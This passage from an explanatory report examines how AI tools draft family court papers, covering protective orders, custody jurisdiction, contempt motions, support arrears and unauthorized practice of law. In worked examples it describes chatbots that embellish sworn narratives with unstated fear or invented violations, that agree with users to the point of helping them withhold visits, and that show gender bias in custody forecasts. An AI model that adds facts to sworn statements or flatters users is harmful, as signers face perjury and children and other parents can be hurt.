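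The draft reads more smoothly than the true version, but it leaves out the squeezing, the lost breath and the threat, partly because nobody asked about them. The judge, who may have only a few minutes, reads about an argument and a grab. He might still grant an order, since the draft describes physical abuse, or he might decide the order can wait for the hearing.

At the hearing, the judge has to decide whether abuse more likely than not happened, often by weighing one person's word against another's. Elena can describe the choking then, but Daniel or his lawyer will ask why she left something so serious out of a form she signed under penalty of perjury. If she truthfully answers that a program shortened her story and she didn't notice, it sounds like an excuse. The choking would have been her best evidence on Monday, but because the form omitted it, it now looks like something she made up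 later.

The added statement about fear could hurt Elena in a different way. It probably does no harm at the temporary stage and may even help. But under questioning, she might say that she was mostly furious and only later thought about dying. The sworn statement would then be false, and the judge would have a reason to doubt the true ones. It also adds nothing legally, because squeezing someone's throat is bodily injury under section 6203 whether or not the victim was afraid.

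Men may be especially exposed to this error. The sociologist Alesha Durfee found that most men who asked for orders against female partners described verbal and physical abuse but did not express fear, according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *Alesha Durfee*. A model that has learned how petitions usually sound could easily add a claim of fear that these men did not make.

Human helpers also reshape petitioners' stories. Trinch's *Disappearing Discourse* describes how interviewers who wrote affidavits for Latina women used the abusers' quoted words to present their clients as victims. Her *Risky Subjects* argues that any detractor can find some way to discredit such a story. One advantage of software is that it can keep the petitioner's original words next to each change.

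The draft asks only for no contact, so the judge may not consider the daycare. Without a custody order, the staff there would generally have no grounds to refuse to hand Mia to her father. Elena can ask for more later, but Daniel is entitled to notice of new requests, and that may mean another court date.

Asking for a protection doesn't guarantee that a judge will grant it. In *Firearm Removal, Judicial Decision Making, and Domestic Violence*, a study of 580 petitions, about half of the petitioners asked for guns to be removed, and judges granted about half of those requests. Judges granted them more often when the petition mentioned physical violence, a threat to kill or a gun that the other person owned, so a ticked box is more likely to succeed when the narrative supports it.

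### Dangers outside the text

Even a good draft can put a victim in danger if her abuser sees it. An abuser who pays for the phone or shares an account may read the chat as she types it, and chat histories often appear on every device where the account is open. In an affidavit published by New Hampshire Public Radio, a Michigan woman said her ex-boyfriend had put tracking apps on her phone and hacked her social media accounts. Electronic filing can also send a confirmation to an inbox the abuser still reads. Using a borrowed laptop and a new email address avoids most of these risks. Madera's court has public computers in its self-help office.

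Deleting a chat isn't reliable protection. In June 2025, the National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV) warned that a federal court had ordered OpenAI to keep even deleted and temporary chats for a *New York Times* lawsuit. NNEDV's *New OpenAI Court Order Raises Serious Concerns...* (2025) noted that survivors might believe those chats were private. The court ended the requirement for new chats a few months later, but the order showed that a judge can override a company's promise to delete chats.

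The form can reveal the petitioner's address, because most California court forms are public and the other person gets a copy of everything. The petitioner can instead give a post office box or, with permission, a friend's address. The state's free Safe at Home program provides a substitute address, but approval can take several weeks, so it won't help someone who has to file today. Another form, CLETS-001, gives police the details they need to enforce the order and stays out of the court file.

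The narrative has no such protection. A chatbot that adds detail to it could include the name of a new employer or the street where the petitioner's sister lives. Even a stay-away request can reveal a location if it lists a workplace the other person doesn't know about. A careful tool would flag every place name in the draft and ask whether the other person already knows it.

Next, an adult who isn't protected by the order must serve Daniel by handing him the papers. In Madera, this must happen at least five days before the hearing, and sheriffs do it for free. Madera County Superior Court repeats the state's warning that serving papers can be dangerous. Daniel will learn everything Elena has sworn when he is served, so she needs to decide beforehand where she and Mia will be that day.

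The risk is greatest if the judge refuses the temporary order. California courts still set a hearing, and Daniel must receive the papers before it can go ahead, but no order protects her in the meantime. She won't learn this from a tool that stops at "download your PDF." She should speak to an advocate before anyone serves him.

In an older study of 355 women that Jordan and colleagues cite, only 40% of those with a temporary order came back to make it permanent. The most common reason for not returning was that the man had stopped bothering them, but 35% said he had talked them out of it and 11% feared retaliation.

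The request can also affect other cases. Elena's statement describes a crime, and a prosecutor can read it. If she later gives the police a different time or sequence of events, a defense lawyer can use the difference against her. She should keep a copy of the statement and take it to any interview. Such differences are more likely if the AI changed her words, because she will tell the police what she remembers, not what the model wrote.

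A person doesn't have to be a citizen to get a protective order, but the Judicial Council advises anyone worried about deportation to consider talking to an immigration lawyer. In California, threatening to report someone's actual or suspected immigration status can count as abuse, so the draft can quote "I'll have you deported" without stating the applicant's status. Leaving it out matters because strangers can read petitions. *Use of immigration status for coercive control in domestic violence protection orders* drew on a sample of 3,579 cases in King County, Washington, where the petitions were public record.

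### A survivor who used ChatGPT, and what advocates think

Fast Company's *How ChatGPT can help abuse survivors represent themselves in court* describes a California doctoral student it calls Ruth, who got a restraining order after her husband pushed her. He had recently graduated from law school, and he responded with requests for orders against her and a series of appeals. Ruth was dealing with 12 cases in seven court systems. She could afford lawyers only occasionally, and a free law firm had dropped her case because he filed so much.

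Soon after ChatGPT came out, Ruth began asking it to explain the legal terms in her husband's papers, and found it much faster than searching the web. She also asked it to write declarations. Vague requests produced generic text, so she learned to specify the length and the kind of abuse, and to ask for legal language in the first person. But she used the results only as "inspiration", because a declaration has to be in the litigant's own words.

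Her method is reasonably safe because of that last precaution. The example prompt she gave the magazine mentions an unstable father and financial and verbal abuse, but no date or incident. A chatbot asked to write 1,000 words from that prompt has to be vague or make things up. Ruth was also unusually well prepared. She was a researcher who was comfortable with technology, and she still spent 20 to 25 hours a week on the litigation. Her success is weak evidence of what a frightened person would do with the same draft on the first night.

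Supporters of AI help point to how hard a request can be to write. In Martinson (2024), *How Courts Can Use Generative AI To Help Pro Se Litigants*, the lawyer Miriam Kim says that generative AI could help people find the words for a restraining order narrative, especially if their English is limited. This is a strong argument, and one safe way to provide that help is to let a petitioner tell her story in Spanish, get a translation and have the English version read back to her in Spanish before she signs. Nonprofit Quarterly presents chatbots built for survivors, such as Aimee Says, as a way to reach people who don't report abuse because of shame, money or immigration status.

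Advocates who work on technology safety are more wary, but they don't reject AI. NNEDV's *The Safety Net Survivor's Guide to AI* says these tools can save time and widen access, but warns that some give advice that sounds human and may be misleading. Wong (2026), in a presentation for Tech Safety Canada, also worries about legal discovery of chats but advises organizations against banning AI, because staff would quietly use it without guidance. Survivors would surely do the same, so a short list of what not to type will help them more than a general warning.

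### The person who isn't there

The accused person may lose his home, his guns and contact with his child until the hearing, about three weeks after filing, without having spoken to the judge. An order issued after the hearing can last up to five years, and violating it can lead to arrest and jail. In California, a finding of domestic violence also counts heavily against a parent who wants custody. Some accusations are false or exaggerated, and at the temporary stage nobody is there to contradict them.

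The law gives the respondent some protection. He must get the papers in time to prepare, he can file a written response on form DV-120 and postpone the hearing once, and the petitioner risks prosecution if she knowingly lies. Petitioners have sometimes had less protection. In the Kentucky study, for example, a judge could deny a request without hearing from the petitioner.

A judge might once have read a confused or thin account as a sign of a weak case. That was never a fair test, and it is less of a safeguard now that a chatbot can make any account sound orderly. Specific facts are a better safeguard because the other person can check and dispute them. Daniel can't disprove "a long history of violence", but he can answer a claim about 6 p.m. on November 21 with a receipt from another city, if he has one. The rule that each sentence must trace back to something Elena said protects him as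 well as her.

Accused people can also use AI to attack their accusers in court. Ruth's husband filed his requests without any reported help from a chatbot, but a chatbot would let a less qualified man do the same. Still, a court can't offer drafting help only to the side that files first. Daniel may have no lawyer either, and he needs the same neutral questions for his response. Before he answers them, he needs a warning that a prosecutor could use his sworn account of that Saturday against him.

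## Can AI safely help with custody and enforcement papers?

A parent who gets a protective order often needs a custody order next, and a parent who already has a custody order may need to enforce it. AI can safely help with the parts of these papers that depend on dates, sums and exact wording, as long as the software uses fixed rules to calculate the dates and sums. It is less safe for describing the other parent. Except in emergencies, a custody case takes months, so there is time to correct a bad draft, but the other parent also has time to look for faults in it.

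Most of the examples here come from Texas, whose Family Code spells out both the custody rules and what an enforcement motion must contain.

### Which state's court can decide

A judge can make a lasting decision about a child only if the case is in the right state. Every state except Massachusetts uses the Uniform Child Custody Jurisdiction and Enforcement Act (UCCJEA) to determine which state that is, according to the Joint Editorial Board for Uniform Family Law's *Commentary on UCCJEA Subject Matter Jurisdiction & Hague Abduction Convention* (2024). Massachusetts may also adopt the act, since its Senate passed a bill to do so 39 to 0 in July 2025, but the bill was still with a House committee in August 2026, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to the uniform child custody jurisdiction and enforcement act* (2025).

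Under the act, the child's home state has priority. That is the state where the child lived with a parent for at least six consecutive months right before the case began. If the child has left, the state keeps its priority for six months after the move, as long as a parent still lives there. A court in another state can normally take the case only if no state qualifies as the home state or the home state declines the case.

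In an invented example, Ava lived in Ohio with both parents from 2021 until May 30, 2026, when her mother moved with her to Texas. Her father stayed in Ohio. No court has made an order about Ava, and her mother wants to file in Texas.

| Question | If she files on November 20, 2026 | If she files on December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When did the six months before filing start? | May 20 | June 4 |
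| Did Ava live in Texas for all of them? | No, she was in Ohio until May 30 | Yes |
| Was Ohio her home state at any point in them, with a parent still there? | Yes | No, she had already left |
| Which state has the first claim? | Ohio | Texas |

Two weeks change the answer, so "we've been here about six months" isn't precise enough. A program can work out the answer from the five-year list of addresses that the parent has to swear to anyway. The Texas Children's Commission's *UCCJEA Flow Chart* (2024) already sets out the rule as yes-or-no questions for child protection cases. The program can't settle whether Ava's mother should wait until December, because Ava's father could file in Ohio first.

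In *Schneer v. Llaurado*, a California family court misapplied the six-month rule by looking only at where a girl had lived in the six months before her father filed. Her mother had taken her to Florida less than six months earlier, so California still had a claim to jurisdiction, and the appeals court sided with the father, according to the opinion published by California Courts. A chatbot would make the same mistake if it applied the six-month rule without the extension for children who recently left the state.

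Parents can't give a state's court power over custody by agreeing to it. The Joint Editorial Board for Uniform Family Law explains that if a court never had that power, its order has to be canceled, and either parent can raise the defect at any time. A chatbot could write an agreed order for two parents in the wrong state, and they might find out years later that it is worthless. This is worse than a fabricated citation like those in Helmold & Mariya, because a parent can delete the citation.

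Three complications call for more than counting.

The act counts a child's "temporary absence" as time in the home state, but courts disagree about what is temporary. In a Texas Supreme Court case, with an opinion by Justice O'Neill, a boy had moved with his mother from Texas to join his father in Tennessee. After more than ten months, she took him back to Texas and filed there within two weeks, arguing that she had only been trying Tennessee out. The court held that "lived" refers to where the child physically was, so Tennessee was his home state regardless of her intentions. North Carolina judges weigh all the circumstances, including the parents' intentions, according to Howell's *Custody jurisdiction* (2025). They treated six months in Japan as temporary because the family was visiting relatives and meant to return, but not eight months in Germany on a military assignment. A program could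 decide the Texas case from dates alone, but it should refer a long absence in North Carolina to a person.

If an Ohio judge had already decided custody, Ohio would normally keep control of that order while Ava's father lived there, no matter how long she had been in Texas. A tool therefore has to check for existing orders before it counts the months a child has lived in a state.

Danger also complicates the choice of state. A parent who flees to another state with a child can ask a court there for temporary emergency protection, even if that state has no other claim to the case and the abuser hurt only the parent, according to *A Practitioner’s Guide to: UCCJEA* (2024), a manual from the domestic violence organization BWJP. The home state can also decline the case for safety reasons. A program that only tells an abused parent to file in the home state could send them back to the place they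 escaped, so it needs to ask about safety first.

### What to say about the other parent

Once the case is in the right state, the judge asks what arrangement is in the child's best interests. That phrase has no standard definition, according to the Child Welfare Information Gateway's *Determining the Best Interests of the Child*, a federal overview. Texas judges use factors from the 1976 case Holley v. Adams, according to DivorceNet's *Texas Child Custody Laws*. The factors include the child's wishes, the child's current and future needs, any danger to the child, each parent's abilities and the stability of each home.

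A tool can turn this list into questions, but it can't decide which of the other parent's faults belong in the petition. Suppose Ava's mother types that the father takes antidepressants, drinks, and twice forgot to pick Ava up from school. A chatbot might write that his "mental illness and alcohol dependency render him an unfit parent". Nothing she typed supports a diagnosis of dependency, and many good parents take antidepressants. The missed pickups are the most useful detail, because they have dates and the school may have a record of them. A better tool would ask how each of these affected Ava. If one had no effect, the mother can still mention it, but she'll know that it is a weak point.

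The choice matters most when there has been violence. The Texas *Family Code* requires a judge to consider evidence that a parent intentionally used abusive force against the other parent or a child in the two years before filing. If there is credible evidence of a "history or pattern" of abuse, the judge can't make the parents joint managing conservators, the Texas term for shared custody. A mother who leaves out the violence to seem reasonable may lose that protection.

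A program can check whether an incident falls within the two years. It should not let a language model add the word "pattern", as in the emergency statement about Leo, because the word has legal consequences in Texas. A list of dated incidents lets the judge decide whether there is a pattern.

Overstatement is also risky. If a parent in a Texas custody case reports the other parent for child abuse, knowing the report has no factual basis, the judge must treat it as knowingly false and impose a penalty of up to $500. The other parent can also use the false report as evidence in the custody dispute, which would usually hurt the reporting parent far more than the fine. Missing an exaggeration in an AI draft isn't knowingly lying, but noticing it and then repeating it to child protection officials could be.

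### Do chatbots favor mothers?

Some parents ask a chatbot what a court is likely to decide, and the answer may affect what they ask for. Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026) tested whether the answer depends on the parent's sex in *Gender Bias in LLMs*. They gave four models a divorce case set in Brno and asked what percentage of time the two children should spend with each parent under Czech law. Both parents worked full-time and earned nearly the same, but the mother had taken parental leave when the children were small.

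Each prompt ended with one damaging fact about one parent. The nine possible facts were depression, heroin use, heavy drinking, secret debts, nightly gaming, hitting the children, hitting the other parent, controlling the children's social lives, and moving the children to Prague without consent. Half of the prompts called the parents Adam and Eve, and half called them Parent1 and Parent2. The researchers ran every combination 20 times on each model, 2,880 runs in all, and got 2,494 usable answers.

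The table shows the average share of time that each model gave to the parent with the damaging fact.

| Model | Adam | Eve | Parent1 | Parent2 | Extra gap with names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 31% | 35% | 33% | 32% | 5 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 49% | 32% | 35% | 15 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25% | 33% | 27% | 30% | 5 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 38% | 41% | 39% | 42% | 0 points |

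The last column is a rough estimate, calculated from the study's averages, of how much the names added to Eve's advantage. Parent2 has Eve's parental leave and slightly lower income, so some of that advantage could come from those facts and not from her name. To account for this, the estimate subtracts the gap between Parent2 and Parent1 from the gap between Eve and Adam, which leaves zero for Llama 3.3.

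The gaps were largest for some of the most serious facts. When a parent had repeatedly injured the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave Adam 27% of the parenting time and Eve 68%. When the parent used heroin, Adam got 19% and Eve got 5%. When the parent moved the children to Prague, Eve got 70%, but Parent2 got 65%, so Eve's name probably had little effect.

The most extreme figures deserve some suspicion. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a violent Parent2 30% of the parenting time, roughly what Eve's 68% would leave for Adam. Either the model strongly favored a violent mother, or the researchers' program sometimes recorded the wrong parent's share. The researchers generally didn't keep the models' full answers, which would have settled the question.

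Harašta and colleagues call their results preliminary. They calculated averages and spreads but did not test for statistical significance. The scenario always mentioned Adam first, which can affect a model's answer, and the parental leave may have suggested that Parent2 was the mother. The models are also small and no longer current, and they were tested on only one family. They predicted an outcome rather than drafting anything, so the study can't show whether a chatbot writes a weaker petition for a father.

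A biased forecast could still do harm before anyone drafts anything, for example by persuading a father not to ask for equal time. The forecast might even describe past practice accurately. Czech law is neutral between the sexes, yet mothers got sole custody in 64.5% of cases in 2024, down from 86.6% in 2012. In Texas, judges must disregard a parent's sex when they decide custody. A parent who wants a chatbot's view can call the two sides Parent A and Parent B to avoid revealing their sex and to protect privacy, but should not rely on any percentage it gives.

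### Changing an order

To change a custody order, a parent usually has to show more than that a new arrangement would be better. In Texas, the most common ground is that the circumstances of the child or a parent have "materially and substantially changed" since the order or the settlement behind it, according to WomensLaw's *Grounds for Modification of Order Establishing Conservatorship or Possession and Access*. Another possible ground is that a child aged 12 or older has told the judge whom they want to live with.

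A parent who wants to take over as the child's main carer must also generally wait a year, according to the Texas State Law Library's *Legal FAQs*. Exceptions include cases where the child's health is in danger, both parents agree, or the main carer has handed the child to someone else for at least six months. To use the danger exception, the parent must file an affidavit, and the judge sets a hearing only if the facts in it are adequate, according to FindLaw's *Modification of Exclusive Right to Determine Primary Residence of Child*.

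A program can count the year and list the exceptions. It can also prevent a common gap in modification papers, which is describing how bad things are now without saying how they were when the judge made the order. Each topic needs two answers:

| Topic | When the judge made the order | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Father's work | Days, home by 5 p.m. | Nights since August |
| Who looks after the child overnight | Father | A neighbor, three nights a week |
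| School | 2 absences that term | 11 absences this term |

The judge decides whether a change is substantial, and the evidence has to support that decision. In *Clifford Zeifman v. Sheryl Diane Michels*, a trial judge had given a mother the sole right to make decisions about her daughter's education. A Texas appeals court reversed that change because the evidence for it was legally insufficient, a problem that better wording can't fix.

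The judge decides from the affidavit alone whether to hold a hearing, so embellishments and omissions are as risky here as in a request for a protective order.

### Can AI drafts make custody disputes worse?

An accurate draft can still do damage, because the parents may have to agree on schools and holidays for another ten years. A father who receives nine pages about his failings may well ask a chatbot to write a longer reply about the mother's. General chatbots make this more likely because they tend to agree with the user and have only one parent's account. Nobody seems to have measured whether AI drafts make custody cases longer or more bitter.

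AI may instead make these papers less hostile. Angry parents wrote furious statements long before chatbots, and a chatbot is good at removing insults if the user asks. A mother who reads a calm version of her own complaint may decide to send that one. The instructions built into the tool probably matter more than the model. A court could instruct its tool to leave out adjectives about the other parent and describe what the child experienced.

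A tool could also offer to draft a proposed parenting plan before a petition. Texas lets parents write an agreed parenting plan, which the judge turns into an order if it is in the child's best interests. An agreed plan is a bad idea when one parent is afraid of the other, so the tool would have to ask about that first, without the other parent present.

Some parents want the conflict to continue. An abusive former partner can keep filing motions to make the other parent miss work, pay a lawyer and see him in court, as Ruth's husband seems to have done with his series of appeals. A chatbot makes such motions quicker to write. It may also make them look more reasonable, so a judge who sees only the latest one could miss the pattern of abuse.

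Courts have some power to stop this. According to Divorce.law's *Frivolous Filing of Suit for Modification*, a Texas judge who finds that a request to change an order is frivolous or designed to harass must say so in the order and make the filer pay the other side's reasonable legal fees, court costs and expenses. This helps a mother with a lawyer more than one without, who has few legal fees to recover, and it does little against a man with no money.

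Some courts can restrict new filings. A judge in Washington State who finds that someone is using litigation to abuse a former partner can require that person to get permission before starting new cases. In England and Wales, section 91(14) of the Children Act 1989 lets a judge bar further applications about a child without the court's permission. Judges have to use these powers carefully, because a parent who files three times in a year may have a child who really is in danger.

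AI can also help a parent respond to a motion. It can compare the new motion with earlier ones and list the allegations a judge has already rejected, with dates and page numbers the parent can check. That list could save the judge hours of reading through the file.

### What contempt requires

An enforcement motion depends less on narrative than a custody petition does. To hold someone in contempt, a judge generally has to find that the order was clear and that the person knew about it, was able to obey it, and chose not to. Each finding requires a different kind of evidence.

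- **A clear order.** An order for "reasonable visitation" names no day or hour, so nobody can say exactly when a parent broke it. The right first step is to ask the judge to make it specific, not to ask for contempt.
- **Knowledge.** The other parent's signature on the order, their presence when the judge made it, or proof that someone delivered it to them can show this.
- **Ability to obey.** A father who lost his job may be unable to pay, and a mother whose car broke down on the highway could not get to the handover.
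- **Willful breach.** A misread calendar is a weaker case than a text saying "you're not getting her this weekend".

States differ on who has to prove what. In Texas, inability to pay is a defense that the parent who owes support must prove.

A person held in contempt can be jailed. Civil contempt is meant to make the person obey, so the order must state what will get them released, such as paying a certain sum. Criminal contempt punishes past violations, and a Texas order that imposes jail or a fine for it must give the date of each violation. If the motion leaves out those dates, the judge can't take them from it.

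### A vague motion and a sufficient one

Under Section 157.002 of the Texas *Family Code*, an enforcement motion must identify the part of the order that the other parent broke, how they broke it and what the filer wants, and the filer or a lawyer must sign it. If the dispute is about time with a child, the motion must also give the date, the place and, where it applies, the time of each violation. For contempt over unpaid support, it must give the amount due and the amount paid on each date.

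In an invented case, an order gives Marcus his daughter on the first, third and fifth weekends of each month, starting on Friday at 6 p.m. at her mother's home. He asks a chatbot for a strong motion and gets this:

> Respondent has repeatedly and willfully refused to let me see my daughter, disregarding this Court's order and our child's wellbeing. I ask the Court to hold Respondent accountable.

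It sounds forceful and fails almost every requirement.

| What Texas requires | Vague draft | Sufficient draft |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the order | "This Court's order" | Order of February 10, 2025, page 7, with the weekend paragraph copied word for word |
| How she broke it | "Repeatedly and willfully refused" | "I knocked and nobody answered. At 6:20 p.m. she texted me, 'She's staying with me.'" |
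| Date, time and place | None | Friday, October 2, 2026, 6 p.m., at her home address, and a separate entry for October 16 |
| What he wants | "Hold her accountable" | Two make-up weekends, a finding of contempt for each date, and his costs |

The details also help him get make-up time. Texas judges must normally order the same type and length of time as the parent lost, so a list of missed weekends shows what he is owed.

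The vague motion might not lose Marcus the case. If the mother objects, the judge must rule on the objection first and, if it is valid, give Marcus a chance to rewrite the motion. He doesn't have to serve the new one separately, but the hearing moves to a later date, and he may miss more weekends in the meantime. If nobody objects, he could reach the hearing with a motion that can't support the punishment he asked for.

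A chatbot that applies the section's requirements can cause a worse problem by filling in missing facts itself. October 2026 had five Fridays, so the model could infer that Marcus was also due to have his daughter on October 30 and list it as a third violation. But he was away for work that weekend and had told her mother not to expect him. If he signed the filing, he would be swearing to a violation that never happened, and her mother could disprove it with one text. A program should calculate the scheduled weekends and then ask a neutral question about each, such as "Did you see your daughter on October 30? If not, why?"

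The answers can also reveal a defense. In Texas, the mother can defend herself against contempt by showing that he voluntarily gave up his time on that date. If he agreed to swap a weekend, he should know before he files that the swap will come up.

### A year of unpaid support

The sums in a child support case need even more care. In another invented Texas case, a father must pay $500 on the first of each month. Every payment he made in 2025 arrived on time, but he did not always pay the full amount.

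| Month (2025) | Due | Paid | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $1,500 | $1,500 | $0 |
| April | $500 | $300 | $200 |
| May | $500 | $0 | $500 |
| June | $500 | $0 | $500 |
| July and August | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| September | $500 | $250 | $250 |
| October | $500 | $0 | $500 |
| November and December | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Total | $6,000 | $4,050 | $1,950 |

In June the father bought his son a $400 laptop and texted the mother, "That's June covered." The laptop doesn't count as child support because the order requires money, and a Texas judge who confirms the debt can reduce it only by credits the law allows. One of those credits could apply if the mother had let the boy live with his father beyond the ordered time and the father had supported him during it, so a program has to ask where the child lived each month. The boy was at his mother's as usual, so the father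 still owes $1,950.

Interest is harder to calculate. Texas charges 6% simple interest a year, but only on the part of the overdue debt that exceeds one month's support. A payment becomes overdue for this purpose on the 31st day after it was due. The debt first passed $500 on June 1, when May's payment became overdue.

| Period | Overdue | Part above $500 | Days | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
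| June 1 to July 1 | $700 | $200 | 31 | $1.02 |
| July 2 to October 1 | $1,200 | $700 | 92 | $10.59 |
| October 2 to October 31 | $1,450 | $950 | 30 | $4.68 |
| November 1 to December 31 | $1,950 | $1,450 | 61 | $14.54 |

The interest comes to $30.83, so the father owes $1,980.83 at the end of the year. Taking 6% of the whole $1,950 would give $117, almost four times the correct interest. Crediting the laptop would wrongly cut the debt to $1,550. A neat table with correct addition could still contain either mistake.

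This is why a calculator should do this work. Current chatbots can run code and rarely get a simple sum wrong, but they still have to determine which rule applies and whether a laptop counts as a payment, and their answers may differ the next time. A language model can then explain the calculator's result without being able to change it.

The mother may not need to do the sums, because Texas lets her attach the official record of payments to her motion, update it at the hearing and use it as evidence, although the father can dispute it.

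### Child support agencies and the risk of jail

Every US state has a child support agency that helps parents collect, free or for a small fee. In Texas it is part of the attorney general's office. These agencies can find a missing parent, take support straight from wages, intercept tax refunds and go to court. They can be slow, they generally don't enforce visiting time, and their lawyers represent the state, not the parent. A drafting tool should still mention them before it starts on a contempt motion, because they are the easiest option.

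Going to the agency is also better than withholding visits. A mother might ask a chatbot whether she can keep her son home until his father pays support, and a chatbot that tends to agree with users could help her write the message to him. Texas judges can't make a parent's time with a child depend on support payments, so she could be accused of contempt herself.

A mother seeking unpaid child support doesn't have to ask for jail. A Texas judge can order payment from the father's wages or enter a money judgment without finding him in contempt, and he won't be earning if he is in jail. If a chatbot turns "make him pay" into a request for jail, she may get less money. He may also get a lawyer, because a Texas judge must appoint one for a parent who faces possible jail and can't afford a lawyer. She could then have to face that lawyer without one of her own.

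Not every state provides a lawyer to a parent facing jail for unpaid child support. In Turner v. Rogers (2011), a South Carolina father had spent a year in jail over unpaid support after a hearing where neither parent had a lawyer. The US Supreme Court held that the Constitution doesn't automatically guarantee a lawyer in such cases, but that the family court should have told him that his ability to pay was the key question and used something like a form to find out about his finances. A well-made guided interview could ask those financial questions well.

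In Texas, a father who says he couldn't pay child support has to prove four things: that he lacked the money, that he had no property he could sell or borrow against, that he tried to borrow and failed, and that he knew of no other legal source. If he types "I lost my job in April", a general chatbot may write a moving account of losing the job, which addresses only the first. A guided interview would also ask whether he had a truck he could sell and whether he had tried to borrow from his bank or his brother.

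He should ask for a lawyer before he answers, though, because his sworn statements about his money can be used to show that he could have paid. An appointed lawyer normally gets at least ten days to prepare. He must also go to the hearing. If he misses it after someone has handed him the papers, the judge can decide the case without him and order his arrest, even if he filed a good written response.

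## Is an AI tool that drafts family court papers practicing law?

US states generally forbid people without a license to do a lawyer's job for someone else, an offense called the unauthorized practice of law. Part of that job is choosing questions whose answers will matter to a judge. A good drafting tool does this when it asks a woman describing an assault whether she could breathe, or a father behind on child support whether he has a truck he could sell. A mother who writes her own motion with a chatbot doesn't commit the offense, because she is entitled to represent herself. The legal risk falls on whoever supplies the tool.

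Under the traditional test, a general chatbot often gives legal advice, and a careful form tool sometimes does too. No US court seems to have held a language model's maker liable for this yet, and lawyers disagree about whether courts should.

### Why states reserve legal work to lawyers

The broad ban on practicing law without a license is fairly recent. Kalish (2026) notes in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* that New Hampshire let every citizen over 21 practice law in 1842, and Indiana opened the profession to every voter in 1851. Illinois was stricter, and in 1841 its supreme court rejected a brief signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent, describing the license rule as a protection against the "unskillfulness of pretenders". According to *Modernizing Unauthorized Practice of Law Regulations to Embrace AI-Driven Solutions* (2025), people without a license could still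 draft documents and give advice outside court in many places until the early twentieth century, when bar associations pushed for wider rules. The National Center for State Courts wrote that paper with the Thomson Reuters Institute, the research arm of the company that owns the legal database Westlaw.

The official reason for the ban is that clients can't judge legal work. A father often learns that he asked for the wrong remedy only when he loses, and by then he may have missed months with his child. Lawyers have to study, pass an exam and show good character, and they can lose their license for misconduct. Critics answer that the rules also protect lawyers from competition. The Center offers some support for this, reporting that many enforcement cases start with a complaint from a lawyer, not from a harmed customer.

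Some forms of unauthorized law practice are felonies in New York, punishable by up to four years in prison, and California can impose a year in jail. Prosecutions are rare, but lawyers and bar associations can also sue, and the Center thinks these private lawsuits worry companies at least as much as prosecution does.

The usual test is whether the tool gives legal information or legal advice, a distinction that court clerks also have to follow. Advice applies the law to one person's facts and recommends something, as in "Your two missed weekends are enough for contempt, so ask for that." Typing up words that someone else chose is neither information nor advice.

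States apply the test so differently that the same app could be lawful in Alaska and risky in Georgia. Georgia bars nonlawyers, explicitly including companies, from supplying legal services or advice. California's statute doesn't define the practice of law, so its courts decide case by case. In Alaska, a person breaks the rule only by claiming to be a lawyer and then representing someone in court or giving paid advice.

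### From divorce forms to legal software

*When technology & regulation clash* (Markovich, 2026) traces this conflict from self-help books through online document companies to AI. Four court decisions from that period show how judges decided what counted as practicing law, and the earliest concerned divorce.

Marilyn Brumbaugh ran a secretarial service in Florida and charged $50 to prepare the papers for an uncontested divorce. She asked customers for their details, prepared the documents she thought they needed, and explained how to file them and what would happen at the hearing. She never claimed to be a lawyer. In Florida Bar v. Brumbaugh (1978), the state's supreme court held that she was practicing law anyway, because her customers relied on her to get the papers right. The court let her keep selling blank forms and general printed explanations, and typing what customers had written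 on their forms. It barred her from telling customers which form to use, how to fill it in or what evidence to bring.

Florida's bar rules now let nonlawyers ask self-represented people for the facts needed to fill in an approved form and explain how to file it, but nonlawyers still may not suggest a remedy.

In Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology (1999), a federal judge in Dallas banned the sale of Quicken Family Lawyer in Texas as unauthorized practice of law. The program, a CD-ROM with more than 100 legal documents, asked about the user's state, marital status and family, then suggested suitable documents and adapted them to the answers. The judge held that this went further than a book of sample forms because the program chose and tailored documents for an individual.

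The ban lasted only months, because the Texas legislature amended the law and the appeals court then threw out the judge's order. Texas now exempts books, forms, computer software and similar products from its definition of law practice, as long as they "clearly and conspicuously" state that they don't replace a lawyer's advice. The decision no longer has legal force, but judges elsewhere later used similar reasoning and reached similar results.

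In re Reynoso (2007) concerned a website that charged $219 to prepare a bankruptcy petition. The software chose where to list each debt and possession on the forms and which property the customer would claim the right to keep from creditors. It also added legal citations. The federal appeals court for the western states held that the site's owner had practiced law without a license, based on those choices and on advertising that promised legal expertise and help with loopholes. The judges limited the ruling to these facts, so software that makes the same choices without such advertising might be allowed.

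In Janson v. LegalZoom (2011), Missouri customers sued LegalZoom, an online company, to recover what they had paid for wills and business documents. They had answered questions on its website, and software had put the answers into a template. An employee checked each document for spelling, consistency and missing answers before the company printed and mailed it. LegalZoom compared itself to the do-it-yourself divorce kits that Missouri's supreme court had allowed in 1978. The judge rejected the comparison because customers fill out a kit themselves, while LegalZoom did the work for them, following rules that people had written. She refused to dismiss most of the claims, but the company settled before a jury heard the case, so no court made a final ruling on whether it had broken the law.

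LegalZoom was also in a dispute with the North Carolina State Bar and sued it under the antitrust laws. They settled in 2015, and the legislature turned the settlement into a statute. A company's website can now generate legal documents from a customer's answers if the company registers with the bar and a North Carolina lawyer has reviewed every template, including every passage that might appear in the finished document. The company must also give up the usual disclaimers of liability.

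### Four tools under the test

The outcomes of the cases depend on who makes the legal choices and whether the customer relies on them. The table shows how these factors apply to the tools a parent might use.

| Tool | Choices it makes for the user | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Blank form with instructions | None | Not practicing law |
| Guided interview | Which questions apply, and which printed options match the answers | Doubtful under Parsons and Janson, but lawful in states with a software exemption |
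| AI narrative helper | Which facts to ask about, include and put first | Unsettled |
| General chatbot | Anything the user asks, including which remedy to seek | Often legal advice in substance, but no ruling yet on whether its maker is practicing law |

Marcus, the father with the missed weekends, gets only information from a blank enforcement form that tells everyone to list the date, place and time of each violation.

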